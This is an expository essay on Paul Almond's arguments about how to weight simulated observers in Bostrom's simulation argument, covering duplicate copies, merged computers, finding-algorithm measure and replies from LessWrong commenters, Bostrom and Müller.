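# Paul Almond on the simulation argument and how to count simulated observers

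## Bostrom's simulation argument and Almond's essays

The simulation argument concerns the odds that we live inside a computer program. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach technological maturity; almost none of those that reach it run many simulations of people like us; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The argument relies on counting observers. If simulated observers (conscious minds that exist because a computer runs a program) vastly outnumber everyone else with experiences like ours, then each of us should expect to be one of them.

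Paul Almond, a British programmer and former computing teacher, disputed Bostrom's way of counting observers. In essays and forum comments from the 2000s to about 2011, he accepted that a computer could run a conscious mind, but denied that all such minds count equally when someone asks which observer they are likely to be. In his view, how a machine physically runs a mind affects the odds of being that mind, but not how the mind feels.

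### From computing power to three alternatives

Bostrom begins with the computing power a simulation would need. Estimates for imitating one human brain range from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Bostrom estimates that a realistic simulation of all human history would take very roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on principles that engineers already understand, might perform 10⁴² operations a second. Such a machine could run an ancestor-simulation, Bostrom's term for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second.

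These figures cover little besides brains. The simulators need only keep the people inside from noticing anything odd, so they can omit the interior of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form and fill in the microscopic world when somebody looks through an electron microscope. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the same answer to critics who calculate that no computer could simulate a whole universe in full detail, which he says the argument never required. He adds that even if full-detail simulations were possible, we would be unlikely to live in one, because the same computing power could run a vastly greater number of simplified ones. That inference already counts each simulated observer once, whatever machinery runs the simulation.

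The counting takes a few lines. Let p be the share of civilisations at our level that reach maturity, q the share of mature civilisations that run ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that those civilisations run. For every unsimulated history there are then, on average, pqN simulated ones. If a history contains on average H people before maturity, there are pqNH simulated people for every H unsimulated ones. The simulated share of all these people is pqNH / (pqNH + H), and H cancels:

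f = pqN / (pqN + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand reaches maturity (p = 0.001), that a tenth of those run ancestor-simulations (q = 0.1), and that each of these runs a million (N = 1,000,000). Then pqN is 100, and f is 100/101, or about 99%. Low values of p and q do little to reduce f while N is large. With N at a million, pq would have to fall to one in a million for f to drop to one half, and Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to have the computing power for far more than a million simulations. So either p is close to zero, or q is, or f is close to one. In 2011 Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a correction to the argument, *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*.

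The value of p could be near zero without humanity dying out soon, because civilisations might stagnate near our present level for a very long time, or collapse into primitive societies that last indefinitely. For q to be near zero, nearly every mature civilisation would have to abstain from running simulations, and nearly every individual within it who had the resources would have to abstain too, or be reliably stopped by law. Bostrom considers whether advanced civilisations might all come to object morally to creating people who will suffer, but he doubts they would, since we tend to see great value in the existence of the human race.

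Bostrom argues that at least one of three possibilities is true, but he does not assert that we are in a simulation. In the FAQ, he gives the third possibility a "substantial probability", declines to put a number on it, and finds no very strong evidence for or against any of the three. Readers often tell him that they accept the argument and that one of the possibilities is obviously true, but they disagree about which. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

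A sceptic may object that the argument undermines itself. Our evidence about what computers can do comes from the world around us, and if that world is a simulation, the evidence may not apply to the reality that contains the computer. Bostrom answers by considering the two cases separately. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true and no further evidence is needed. If we are not, the evidence is what it seems to be and the original reasoning holds. This reply successfully defends the three-way claim, but it gives us no independent way to learn how many simulations the underlying reality contains or what sort of machines run them. This limitation matters more to someone who thinks the type of machine affects the odds that we are in a simulation.

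### What the argument takes for granted about minds

A substrate is the physical stuff that runs a mind, such as neurons or chips. Substrate independence is the view that a mind can run on any suitable substrate. Without it, a planet full of computers might contain no simulated observers. Bostrom assumes a modest version of this view, in which a program that copies the computational structure of a human brain in fine detail, such as down to individual synapses, would in fact have experiences. He doesn't need the stronger claim that any computer that behaves like a person is conscious. Chemicals smaller than a synapse may matter too, as long as they affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computations.

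Some philosophers reject even the modest version. John Searle, whose Chinese room argument is the best-known attack on machine consciousness, holds that running the right program is not enough to make a system understand anything. A more recent draft, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, defends the possibility of consciousness in unfamiliar materials but grants that an exact duplicate of humanlike thought, and so presumably of humanlike experience, is unlikely in a substrate different from ours. If this is right, it would weaken Bostrom's argument, which depends on counting minds like ours, because even a large number of very different machine minds would give us little reason to think we are among them.

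Almond does not attack the argument at this point. In *Indirect Mind Uploading*, Almond (2006) discusses Searle's position and thinks it wrong, but notes that even if it were right, a future society could build something physically similar to a brain instead of writing a program. Almond also asks the reader to imagine doctors replacing a patient's dying brain cells, a few at a time, with artificially grown ones that behave identically, and to name the stage at which they have effectively killed the patient. Almond uses the case to show that the matter is not clear-cut, and says explicitly that it is not a proof. Almond went on to ask for a cut-off point regularly, and the later work on simulated minds relies heavily on this demand.

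Almond used "substrate dependence" to mean that a mind's substrate affects its statistical weight but not its experience. Despite its name, this view is compatible with Bostrom's assumption that consciousness is substrate-independent, which Almond also accepted.

### From "most observers" to "probably me"

Knowing how many people are simulated doesn't tell you whether you are one of them, so Bostrom adds what he calls a bland indifference principle. Let x be the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who are simulated. If you know x, and nothing else you know makes you more or less likely than the others to be simulated, then your degree of belief that you are in a simulation should equal x. With the numbers above, it should be about 99%.

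Bostrom supports the principle with an example from genetics. He argues that if x% of the population carry a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects and no known link to anything observable, then until you are tested, you should believe to degree x% that you carry it. This holds even though the carriers have different personalities and lives. He also supports the principle with a betting argument, in which nearly everyone wins if everyone bets that they are in a simulation and nearly everyone is.

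The same reasoning applies to the objection that we may be an early generation, living before anyone has built the simulations. The podcaster Joe Rogan pressed Bostrom on this in a 2019 conversation. Bostrom replies that we could be early, but that nobody can tell from the inside which generation they belong to, and that if everyone with experiences like ours guessed they were early, almost all of them would be wrong.

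The principle applies only to the question of which observer you are, and only when you have no information that bears on the answer. Bostrom says this distinguishes it from the Doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random sample from all the humans who will ever live, even though we know what century it is. Reasoning about which observer you are likely to be, given that you exist and have the evidence you have, is called anthropic reasoning.

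Neither the genetic example nor the bet helps to decide what counts as one observer. Everyone in the genetic example is a separate human being with one body and one brain, so there is no reason to give some carriers more weight than others. Whether the bet pays off for "almost everyone" depends on how one counts observers. Programs are harder to count because a technician can run the same program on two machines, or build one machine with duplicate parts. Bostrom treats the case in which all the minds are exactly alike as the easier one for the principle, but Almond and his readers later disagreed most over cases close to this one.

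Bostrom gives up plain totals if the universe is infinite, because it may then contain infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many others, and the ratio between them is undefined. In the FAQ, he proposes using densities instead. The method starts with a sphere around the computer running our simulation, at the bottom level of reality, and calculates what fraction of the observations inside the sphere are of the kind in question. The density is the value this fraction approaches as the sphere grows without limit. Every observation inside each sphere still counts equally, whereas Almond proposed changing the weights.

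### Almond and the essays

Almond wrote as a private individual. The most direct account of Almond's background comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, where steven0461 (2009), in *Taking Occam Seriously*, recommended Almond's website. Almond noticed the visitors in the site's logs and joined the conversation under the name PaulUK. When another member asked who Almond was, Almond replied that he was interested in these issues, did not work at a university, and had been a programmer and a teacher of computing. Almond cheerfully agreed with a critic that an essay on why space has three dimensions was not convincing, and explained a policy of leaving old articles online after a change of mind, perhaps with a note added. Each essay is therefore evidence of what Almond thought when writing it.

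The website held more than ninety pieces, about a third of them on the design of artificial intelligence. Six works bear on simulation and the weighing of minds:

| Work | Date |
|---|---|
| *Indirect Mind Uploading* | Reprinted in late 2006; footnotes cite web pages read in June 2003 |
| *Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value* (seven parts) | Parts 1 to 3 online by May 2009; the rest later |
| *On Causation and Correlation* (two parts) | 2010 |
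| *The Principle of Modal Realism Equivalence* | No date in the surviving list |
| *Can you retroactively put yourself in a computer simulation?* | No date in the surviving list |
| *On God, Evil and Simulation* | No date in the surviving list |

The seven-part series is Almond's main work on counting observers. Almond wrote on LessWrong that Part 1 uses thought experiments about combining computers to examine how hardware affects probability, and that Part 2 addresses the reply that extra copies of a mind make no difference. Part 3 is about how to decide which program, if any, a physical object is running. Almond then took a long break from the series and returned partly to answer objections from LessWrong members. *On Causation and Correlation* is about decision theory, and Almond described it as a defence, with fairly major qualifications, of choosing the act that would be the best news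 about the world.

Almond's site went offline in 2013. Most of the essays survive in the Internet Archive, in copies from around 2012 or earlier, and the website Reducing Suffering has a list of links to them. A few articles disappeared before anyone archived them. The *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* republished *Indirect Mind Uploading*, and Almond made many of the same arguments more briefly and combatively in comments on LessWrong.

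*Indirect Mind Uploading* describes a way somebody might come to run a great many simulations of one person, though it is not about Bostrom's argument. To survive death without a brain scan, you record as much of your life as you can, and a future computer searches the possible human brains for one that fits the records. Almond begins with a mind picked at random and narrows the possibilities, first to people who could have lived in the twenty-first century and then to those who fit a particular school report, set of bank statements and diary. The computer runs a model of the brain inside a model of its world, compares the result with the recordings, adjusts both models and tries again. Once the match is good enough, it disconnects the brain from the modelled past and lets it carry on living in the real world or a virtual one.

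This testing would probably involve running many versions of you in simulated worlds. Almond remarks that anyone now thinking of making such an archive might be struck by "an extremely paranoid speculation" about their current status. Almond finds the thought amusing and doesn't pursue it, but it is close to Bostrom's reasoning applied to a single life, with one original and many simulated versions who remember the same childhood. Almond also lists motives a future society might have for reconstructing people, including kindness, entertainment, education and historical research. Such motives would increase Bostrom's q, while repeated test runs would add simulated observers without adding whole simulated civilisations.

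The test runs also show why the method of counting matters, since many would be nearly identical and some might run on very different machines. A plain head count gives each run the same weight as the original. Almond held that we cannot treat all copies equally regardless of substrate, because how a machine implements a mind affects that mind's measure, the statistical weight it carries when you ask which observer you are.

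The chance of being in a simulation could depend heavily on how much simulated observers count. Suppose they have an average weight of w, while an unsimulated person has a weight of one. The simulated share would then be wpqN / (wpqN + 1). In the earlier example, a weight of one hundredth would cut the chance of being in a simulation from 99% to 50%, and a weight of ten would raise it to 99.9%. Bostrom's formula is the special case in which w equals one.

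## Whether identical copies of a mind count separately

In a LessWrong discussion started by steven0461, Almond asked readers to imagine that a technician has copied your mind into software. A billion computers run exactly the same simulation, in which you are about to open a box and see a red ball. One more computer runs a simulation in which the ball is blue. You know all this, and you know that you are one of the simulated versions, but you can't tell which from your experience so far. Almond held that you should expect red. If each running copy counts once, the chance of blue is one in 1,000,000,001.

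Almond acknowledged that a common answer is 50/50. On this view a billion runs of one program are still one program, so there are only two observers, one for each colour, and you have no reason to favour either. The disagreement affects the simulation argument whenever simulators run the same simulation more than once. If identical copies don't count separately, a second run of the same history adds no observers, and N in Bostrom's formula has to be the number of different simulations.

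### Merging two computers into one

In Part 1 of *Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value*, on combining computers, Almond asks how likely you are to be in computer A, B or C. The following example is not Almond's.

Computers A and B both run the red simulation, and computer C runs the blue one. Someone who counts machines gives a 2/3 chance of being in the red simulation. A and B run in step, so each wire in A always carries the same signal as the matching wire in B. An engineer places A and B side by side and joins each wire and switch in A to its match in B, one at a time. The signals stay the same throughout, and the simulated people notice nothing. The result is one red computer, with parts twice as thick as they need to be, and one blue computer. Someone who counts machines now gives a 1/2 chance of being in the red simulation. If the probability fell all at once, it fell when the engineer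 made one particular connection, and it is hard to see why that connection would matter more than the others.

To avoid a sudden fall, the odds could either drop a little with each joint or stay at 2/3, in which case the thick computer counts for as much as two thin ones. Almond concluded, in a line from Part 1 that a commenter called loqi quoted, that the more redundancy an implementation of you has, the more likely it is to be the one causing your experiences.

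The puzzle is older than Almond's series. On the Extropians mailing list, Hal Finney had described a computer whose wires and transistors take up twice the usual area. Harvey Newstrom (1998), in a reply headed *Is the original alive?*, agreed that cutting the parts in half "increases the number of circuits but destroys nothing". Finney then proposed putting a divider down the middle of the parts and switching it electrically between conducting and insulating. If an insulated pair of circuits makes two observers and a connected pair makes one, flipping the switch adds or removes an observer.

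### Almond's case against 50/50

The merging puzzle doesn't arise for people who answer 50/50, because they count A and B as one observer both before and after the engineer's work, and so give red a chance of 1/2 throughout. Almond therefore made three other arguments against their view.

One difficulty with counting identical copies as one is that trivial changes can greatly alter the probabilities. Suppose somebody edits the billion red programs so that each shows a slightly different speck of dust on the box. The red programs are no longer identical, so they now count as a billion programs instead of one, and the chance of seeing blue drops from a half to about one in a billion.

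Almond also argued that it is hard to say where a program ends and its surroundings begin. Any physical system is trivially a simulation of itself, so a room containing a red computer simulates a room containing a red computer, and one could validly treat the room as part of the program. Because no two rooms are exactly alike, no two of the billion programs would then be the same.

Two runs of the same program can also differ physically inside the computer. A switch might be at 11.964 volts in one run and 11.985 volts in another, with both voltages representing the same binary digit. An engineer would call the runs identical. Almond argued that one could equally describe them as two programs, each simulating a computer with its own voltages, and that considering only the ones and zeros is "just a preferred interpretation".

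The arguments about rooms and voltages work best against someone who identifies an observer with a program. A critic can instead identify an observer with a stream of experience, and then the voltages don't matter as long as the experience is the same. loqi leaned this way, agreeing with Almond that counting programs amounts to counting machines, but treating both as different encodings of one experience. loqi added that if a few hundredths of a volt were enough to make two programs different, the only identity left would be that of exact physical states. The argument from sensitivity is harder to avoid, because streams of experience can also differ by a visible speck of dust. loqi knew this and was not bothered by it.

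### The objection that you will see both balls

loqi's main objection was to the question itself. A mind has no geographical location, loqi argued; only the machines that implement it do. If A and B run the same mind, then that mind is on both, and "I am in A" does not exclude "I am in B". There is no probability to divide between them.

In the ball case, all billion and one simulations contain the same experiences until the box opens, so on this view you have no reason to identify with one set of machines over another. If the later experiences of every copy are yours, you are certain to see both a red ball and a blue one. Even 50/50 odds would be a mistake, because they treat the two outcomes as mutually exclusive. Extra hardware doesn't change what you should expect; it only means that your experiences are encoded in more places.

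The philosopher Arnold Zuboff had already published a similar position. Zuboff (1990) imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious side by side while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You do not seem to switch places at any single stage, yet the end result looks as if you had. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings.

Almond answered loqi by moving the question to a time after the copying. In his version, you already have proof that you are one of the software versions, and the box is still closed. You therefore only have to decide which kind of simulation you are in now, not which future copy will be "you". Almond thought you should expect red because far more of the simulations are red.

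Almond also asked readers to imagine they are running on a billion identical machines and somebody is about to switch off 90% of them. The number of machines might then matter to the person inside. Almond compared the situation with quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which someone sets up a device that kills them in most branches of a many-worlds universe and expects to find themselves in a branch where they survive. In another of Almond's cases, a visitor from the outside world will log in to some of the machines while all the simulations are still identical, and the person inside wonders how likely they are to meet the visitor.

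loqi agreed that asking after the copying made the question more precise, and admitted to having no good answer to the billion-to-one case. But loqi still anticipated seeing both balls, since nothing in the experience of the copies had yet set them apart. Meeting the visitor and not meeting the visitor were likewise both guaranteed. Switching off 900 million machines would leave fewer encodings of the person to find, and nothing else would change. loqi thought this unlike quantum suicide, which leaves behind a world that the person once lived in and no longer does.

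A more recent paper, *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), also argues that what you should expect does not depend on the number of copies. It claims that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the lives of the people in it, and that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain (a brain assembled by random fluctuations of matter), however many of them exist.

The switch-off case will persuade only readers who already think each machine has its own observer, which loqi denied. But loqi's view has a serious gap, because if you are certain to see both balls, it is unclear what odds you should accept on a bet about the colour, or why a blue ball should surprise you more than a red one.

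### Bostrom on duplicated brains

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that the same gap appears in ordinary science. Duplication is his name for the view that two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences, and Unification is his name for the view that they share one. He considers a universe so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere. Astronomers measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in such a universe some observers get a reading of 3.1. We can trust our reading because most people who take one get an accurate result. Under Unification, however, each possible experience exists only once, and there are presumably as many possible ways to experience a reading of 3.1 as a reading of 2.7. Accurate readings are then no longer in the majority, and we learn nothing from the measurement.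 This is a strong reason to count copies, and it applies equally to the 50/50 answer in the ball case.

Bostrom also makes an ethical argument against Unification, under which copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. If the universe is infinite and already contains every possible brain state, nobody could cause any pain at all. In a 2008 mailing-list reply, Bruno called this "wishful thinking" and said that ethics survives because some histories are relatively rare and others common. His reply gives weight to how common an experience is, which is part of the way to Almond's position.

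Others argue that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined, so copying a happy or painful experience makes no moral difference. The post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* calls this the Ignore-Copies view. Bostrom tries to define the number by splitting one computer into two, the reverse of the merging puzzle.

Bostrom starts with a computer made of copper wires and imagines a plane running down the middle of each wire, with no current crossing it. He then slides a thin insulating sheet into the plane, and finally cuts through the sheet and moves the halves far apart. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and the last step only separates circuits that already work independently, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the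 obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards, the two halves would diverge if they received different inputs. Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends on what would happen in such hypothetical cases. In his model, signal strength plays no part in the computation, so Almond's two voltages would not make two programs.

Bostrom disagrees with Almond about redundancy. He imagines a computer in which every logic gate, the basic switching part, has a duplicate beside it, and the outputs of each pair rejoin before the next step. He thinks doubling every gate adds no mind, because a single gate is far too simple to have an experience. A second stream of experience begins to appear only when the duplicate circuits run separately over a large enough part of the machine for long enough.

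Bostrom also considers dividing a computer with insulation that lets each signal through with some probability. With perfect insulation there are two minds, and with none there is one. To work out what happens in between, he turns to a single computer with unreliable parts. Its gates might give the right output 99% of the time, and by luck it might complete a whole run without an error. If engineers made the gates steadily less reliable until their outputs were random, there would be no sharp point at which the experience vanished. He infers that the quantity of experience shrinks smoothly, so that a system might produce 0.85 of a mind, and that a partly divided computer can likewise hold a fractional number of minds. The experience feels the same at any quantity, but if a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, there is less pain in the same sense as when one person has it instead of two.

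This quantity resembles Almond's measure, since it varies by degrees and nobody can notice it from the inside. But it lets people who count minds answer the merging puzzle. If the two red computers amount to 1.5 minds at some point in the merger, the chance of red is then 1.5/2.5, or 60%. The probability falls gradually from 2/3 to 1/2, so the puzzle doesn't force anyone to accept that redundancy counts. However, Bostrom has to accept that flipping Finney's switch changes the number of minds even if every actual signal stays the same.

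*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* works out what follows if thicker computers count for more. If you could be either a thin computer or a thicker one, you would have to give the thicker one a probability of 2/3 if it is twice as thick, and 1000/1001 if it is a thousand times as thick. The post objects that a double computer would then be two people in a box, and you could knock and ask them how many dinners to order. This test is weaker than it looks, because two entirely separate computers wired to one loudspeaker would also give a single answer.

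*Weighting the probability of being a mind* takes the opposite view and proposes weighting each mind by the amount of matter that computes it, perhaps measured by mass or number of electrons. Neither splitting a circuit nor flipping Finney's switch then changes the total weight. The drawback is that an engineer could raise your odds of being in a particular computer by fitting it with thicker wire.

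Any rule of this kind must also compare chips with neurons. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, argues that a realistic digital emulation of a brain would have orders of magnitude less conscious experience than the brain itself. If each simulated observer counted a thousandth as much as an unsimulated one, the 99% chance of being simulated in the earlier example would fall to about 9%. Almond's redundancy rule could raise or lower this figure, depending on how much spare hardware the simulators build in.

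## Whether minds that are harder to find count for less

Two machines that run the same mind can differ in how hard that mind is to find, as well as in how many duplicate parts they have. An engineer with a full description of the hardware might spot the mind at once in one machine, while in the other it might be so scrambled that finding it takes an enormous decoding program. Almond held that the scrambled mind has less measure. He was responding to a well-known argument against treating minds as programs.

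### A wall that runs any program

John Searle argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that, if you can freely decide what each movement stands for, you can find a reading under which the wall is running WordStar, an early word processor. Under another reading, it runs a program for a human mind. Searle called this universal realizability, and concluded that which program an object runs depends on the observer as well as the physics. In the discussion that steven0461 started, a commenter called gjm pointed out that Hilary Putnam had published a clearer and more rigorous version in *Representation and Reality*, two years before Searle's 1990 version.

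Reducing Suffering describes five gas molecules and a simple computer whose state consists of five numbers. To make the gas "run" the computer for three steps, you note where each molecule is at each step and declare that its position stands for the matching number in the computer's state, which takes fifteen declarations in all. In Part 3 of *Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value*, Almond went further and said that a complex enough interpretation could get any algorithm from a single electron. Reducing Suffering calls this doubtful, because running a program usually means having a separate physical state for each state of the program.

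Ordinary computers need interpreting too. A machine that takes in 0001 and 0001 and puts out 0010 seems to be adding one and one. If you read the digits from right to left, however, it turns 8 and 8 into 4, and if you swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it turns 14 and 14 into 13. The usual way of reading the digits is also an interpretation, though a simpler one.

Almond takes universal realizability "at face value", so he accepts that every interpretation of the wall is correct and that the wall does run a human mind. He still has to explain why you shouldn't expect to be that mind.

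### Measure as a share of finding algorithms

A finding algorithm is a program that takes a description of a physical system and picks out a mind in it. Almond defined a mind's measure as the share of all possible finding algorithms that find something like it. Algorithms that find a given mind are common when the shortest of them is short and rare when even the shortest is very long, so Almond used the length of the shortest one as a guide to the mind's measure.

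Suppose we write every finding algorithm as a string of ones and zeros. If a 10-bit string finds a mind, so does every longer string that begins with those 10 bits and ignores the rest, and these make up 1/1024 of all strings. This suggests a simple rule, though not one Almond gives. If the shortest finder has k bits, the mind gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so a mind whose shortest finder is 10 bits longer gets 1/1024 of the weight. The rule doesn't count finders that begin differently from the shortest one. Reducing Suffering independently proposed a similar weight for deciding how much a physical system's possible experiences matter morally.

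loqi asked who is supposed to be doing the finding, and whether a mind that nobody outside can reach would have a measure of zero. On Almond's definition nobody has to look, because the count covers all possible programs and not the observers who happen to exist. Almond said that measure had nothing to do with whether a mind was connected to the outside world. If you could exist in one of two ways, with measures of X and 0.001X, you should think the first more likely, but neither would feel different.

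The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Translating between two general-purpose languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians can often ignore when comparing very long programs. Almond can't ignore it, because a difference of ten bits changes the odds a thousandfold. In the essay *What is a Low Level Language*, Almond proposed testing languages against each other to find the one least biased towards particular uses. One reader replied that this only exchanges one bias for another, and Almond later said the essay was "probably not without its flaws".

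### The mind that encrypts itself

Almond's main argument for letting measure fall gradually concerns a mind living in a virtual world. The mind encrypts itself in an endless series of steps, each making it slightly harder to detect. Almond asked when the mind ceases to exist. Any answer would mean that one small step destroyed it, and Almond thought any choice of step would be arbitrary. It seems just as odd to say that the mind half exists, since it is unclear what half existing would feel like. If each step lowers only the mind's measure, its experience can stay the same throughout.

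Almond returned to the red and blue balls, this time with one simulation of each colour. He imagined someone making the blue simulation harder to find, a little at a time. If you answer 50/50 only when both are equally easy to find, that answer never applies, because no two real systems are exactly alike. If you rule out the blue simulation at some point, you have to say at which step. If you never rule it out but think it less likely at each step, you agree with Almond. Under the 2⁻ᵏ rule, one extra bit cuts the chance of blue from 1/2 to 1/3, and ten extra bits cut it to 1/1025.

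You could also stay at 50/50 no matter how well hidden the blue version is. But if every reading is correct and every mind counts equally, then minds in walls count as much as minds in brains. Almond warned that an AI reasoning this way would keep finding "compressed human minds woven into Microsoft Windows". That is a reason to give hidden minds less weight, but only for people who already agree that the wall contains one.

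Encryption also shows that a mind can be hard to find in practice without needing a long finder. If the mind is encrypted with a 256-bit key, a finder with the key built in would be up to 256 bits longer, but another finder could try every key until a mind appeared. That program might take longer than the age of the universe to finish, but it could be short, since it needs only a loop and a way of recognising a mind. If measure depends on the finder's length and not on its running time, strong encryption may reduce the mind's measure very little.

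### Silas Barta's objections

Silas Barta, another commenter in the thread, thought the wall posed no real problem. A computer's screen and keyboard keep translating its internal states in the same way. A wall's molecules move at random, so you have to keep adding to your interpretation to keep getting WordStar out of them. Your interpretation is then doing the computing, and the wall contributes only noise.

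Almond replied that a forced reading might rely on some regular structure rather than randomness, and that we might care about only ten seconds of the program, for which a fixed interpretation would be enough. Almond's own theory can also account for much of Barta's point. If a reading needs one more bit at every step, its weight halves each time, and after a hundred steps it is below one in 10³⁰. But the reply about ten seconds raises a problem. Reducing Suffering notes that such weights strongly favour programs that run for only a few steps, because even a contrived reading of them is short. Very brief minds might then have much of the measure.

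Barta also proposed that an object runs a program, at least partially, if learning what the object does tells you something about the program's results. Almond had accepted this view in the 1990s but later gave it up, because your brain requires a finder too, and the view might imply that you only partly exist.

Barta's sharpest objection was that a finder, the program used to locate a mind, has found nothing if it is longer than the mind's own program. If you need a program of 10²¹ + 1 bits to get a 10²¹-bit mind out of a wall, the simplest explanation is that you wrote the mind yourself, using one more bit than you needed. Barta compared this to buying a computer on condition that you check every answer by hand. Almond agreed that such a computer would be useless and that he would want a refund, but he would also want one if the checking program had 10²¹ − 1 bits. The machine becomes useless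 long before the checking program gets that long, and nothing special happens when the finder becomes longer than the program it finds.

Almond's reply works against a sudden cut-off, but Barta doesn't need one. The weight could fall in a straight line, from one when no finder is needed to zero when the finder is as long as the program. The last bit would make no noticeable difference because the weight would already be almost zero. Ten extra bits out of 10²¹ would barely change a mind's weight under this rule, whereas under the 2⁻ᵏ rule they divide it by about a thousand. The encryption argument supports some gradual decline, but the steep decline of the 2⁻ᵏ rule depends on Almond's decision to count programs.

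### Chalmers on what it takes to run a program

David Chalmers answered Putnam by denying that the wall runs the program. In a passage that Reducing Suffering quotes, he argues that if a system runs a program, its steps from one state to the next must be reliable. The wall happened to go from state *a* to state *b*, but it might have gone to *c* if conditions had been slightly different. A real computer would still have made the right transition, and it would have followed a different branch of the program if its input had been different. Running a program therefore requires the right causal structure, which a list of meanings written after the event doesn't provide.

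Mark Bishop objected that Chalmers's view makes experience depend on parts of a program that never run. A programmer who knows what input a conscious program will receive could delete every branch that the input doesn't use and write in the values that the variables will take. The shortened program would perform almost the same operations, but it could no longer respond correctly to other inputs. On Chalmers's view, it might be less conscious, or not conscious at all, even though the deleted branches were never going to run.

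Someone who accepts Chalmers's answer doesn't need Almond's measure to deal with walls. But the encrypted mind's computer still makes every transition reliably and would still respond correctly to new inputs. It therefore has the right causal structure, and Chalmers's test gives no reason to count the mind for less than an unencrypted one. Almond could ask how reliable a machine has to be, since real computers fail too. Reducing Suffering combines the approaches by using reliability, responses to other inputs and simplicity to decide how much weight a reading gets.

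### Dr Evil's compressed minds

A story on LessWrong shows what could go wrong if hidden minds counted fully. In 2045, researchers are about to switch on an AI that will work out what humanity wants, giving every human mind equal weight. Dr Evil can scan his own brain and wants to add a trillion copies of himself, which would leave everyone else with less than 1% of the weight. He gives each copy a slightly different experience. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, so he compresses the trillion into a single archive, which fits because the copies share so much information.

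Almond, by then posting as PaulAlmond, replied that compression has an "existential cost". To find one of these minds, a program has to decompress the archive and specify which copy to extract. Picking out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. Under the 2⁻ᵏ rule, each copy therefore has about a trillionth of the weight it would have without a label, so all of them together weigh about as much as one unlabelled copy. The decompression program reduces their weight further. Almond added that the copies would no longer be nearly identical after running for any length of time, so Dr Evil could keep them small only by giving them very little experience.

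But Almond also said that a trillion identical copies running on separate machines would count separately. This looks inconsistent, because finding one particular machine among a trillion also requires a 40-bit label. If the label reduces the weight of the compressed copies, it should reduce the weight of the separate ones just as much. The same reasoning would invalidate Bostrom's counting, since a million simulations would each need a 20-bit label and would together weigh about as much as one.

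One possible solution is to give the finder one machine at a time. Copies on separate machines then need no labels, while copies in the archive still do. This gives the result Almond wanted, but it requires a rule for where one machine ends and the next begins, and Almond had argued in his discussion of rooms and computers that no such boundary is fixed.

The finder could instead receive a description of the whole world, in which case it would need an address to locate anyone. If there are about 10¹⁵ places to look, an address takes 50 bits. That applies to an ordinary person and to each of Dr Evil's separate copies, so they all count equally. A compressed copy needs 50 bits for the archive and 40 more for its label. Almond may have had something like this in mind when remarking that you can add random bits to the finder for anyone's brain. However, Almond's definition includes every possible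 finder, and some take shortcuts, such as going straight to the largest computer on Earth, so addresses need not all be the same length.

The length of the shortest finder therefore separates the two cases only if we add a rule about what the finder receives, and Almond's reply about Dr Evil doesn't state one.

### What this does to Bostrom's odds

Suppose such a rule exists and separate simulations count separately. If there are 100 simulated observers for every unsimulated one, giving each simulated observer 0.001 times the weight of an unsimulated one cuts the chance of being simulated from 99% to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Under the 2⁻ᵏ rule, this weight means the shortest finder for a simulated observer is about ten bits longer than the one for an unsimulated person.

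| Extra bits needed to find a simulated observer | Weight of each | Chance of being simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fewer | 1,024 | 99.999% |
| None | 1 | 99% |
| 5 more | 1/32 | 76% |
| 10 more | 1/1,024 | 9% |
| 20 more | About 1/1,000,000 | 0.01% |

Almond did not make this calculation in the LessWrong comments, or conclude there that we are probably unsimulated.

Measure could just as easily raise the odds that we are simulated. Simulators who want to watch the people inside might label each stored mind so that a short program could read it, whereas a program looking for a mind in a brain would have to interpret unlabelled chemistry. But Reducing Suffering mentions an argument that brains represent quantities more naturally than computers do, because a neuron's firing rate is itself a quantity, while a binary number needs a code to interpret it. Simulators short of storage might also compress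 the simulated minds, as Dr Evil did, which would make them harder to find.

A difference of twenty bits, which is less information than three typed characters, is enough to move the answer from 99% to almost zero. Nobody can estimate the length of the shortest finder for a human brain that accurately, and the choice of programming language alone could change it by more than twenty bits. Almond's theory therefore gives a reason to doubt Bostrom's 99%, but no usable figure to replace it.

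### Müller and the later parts of the series

The physicist Markus Müller also uses program lengths to work out what you should expect, but he doesn't count simulated observers. In *Algorithmic idealism*, the probability of a string of data is the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all the programs that produce it, where *l* is the length of each program. Almond considers programs that find a mind in a physical system. Müller instead starts from your present state, including your memories, and predicts the next one using a general method for extending patterns. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether you are "really" the simulated copy or the unsimulated one. You can still ask whether the Moon is about to vanish and be replaced by a laughing creature who says it made you. Müller thinks this is unlikely, however many simulations there are, because nothing in your past suggests it. Almond would change the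 weights in Bostrom's formula, whereas Müller rejects the step from "most observers are simulated" to "I am probably simulated".

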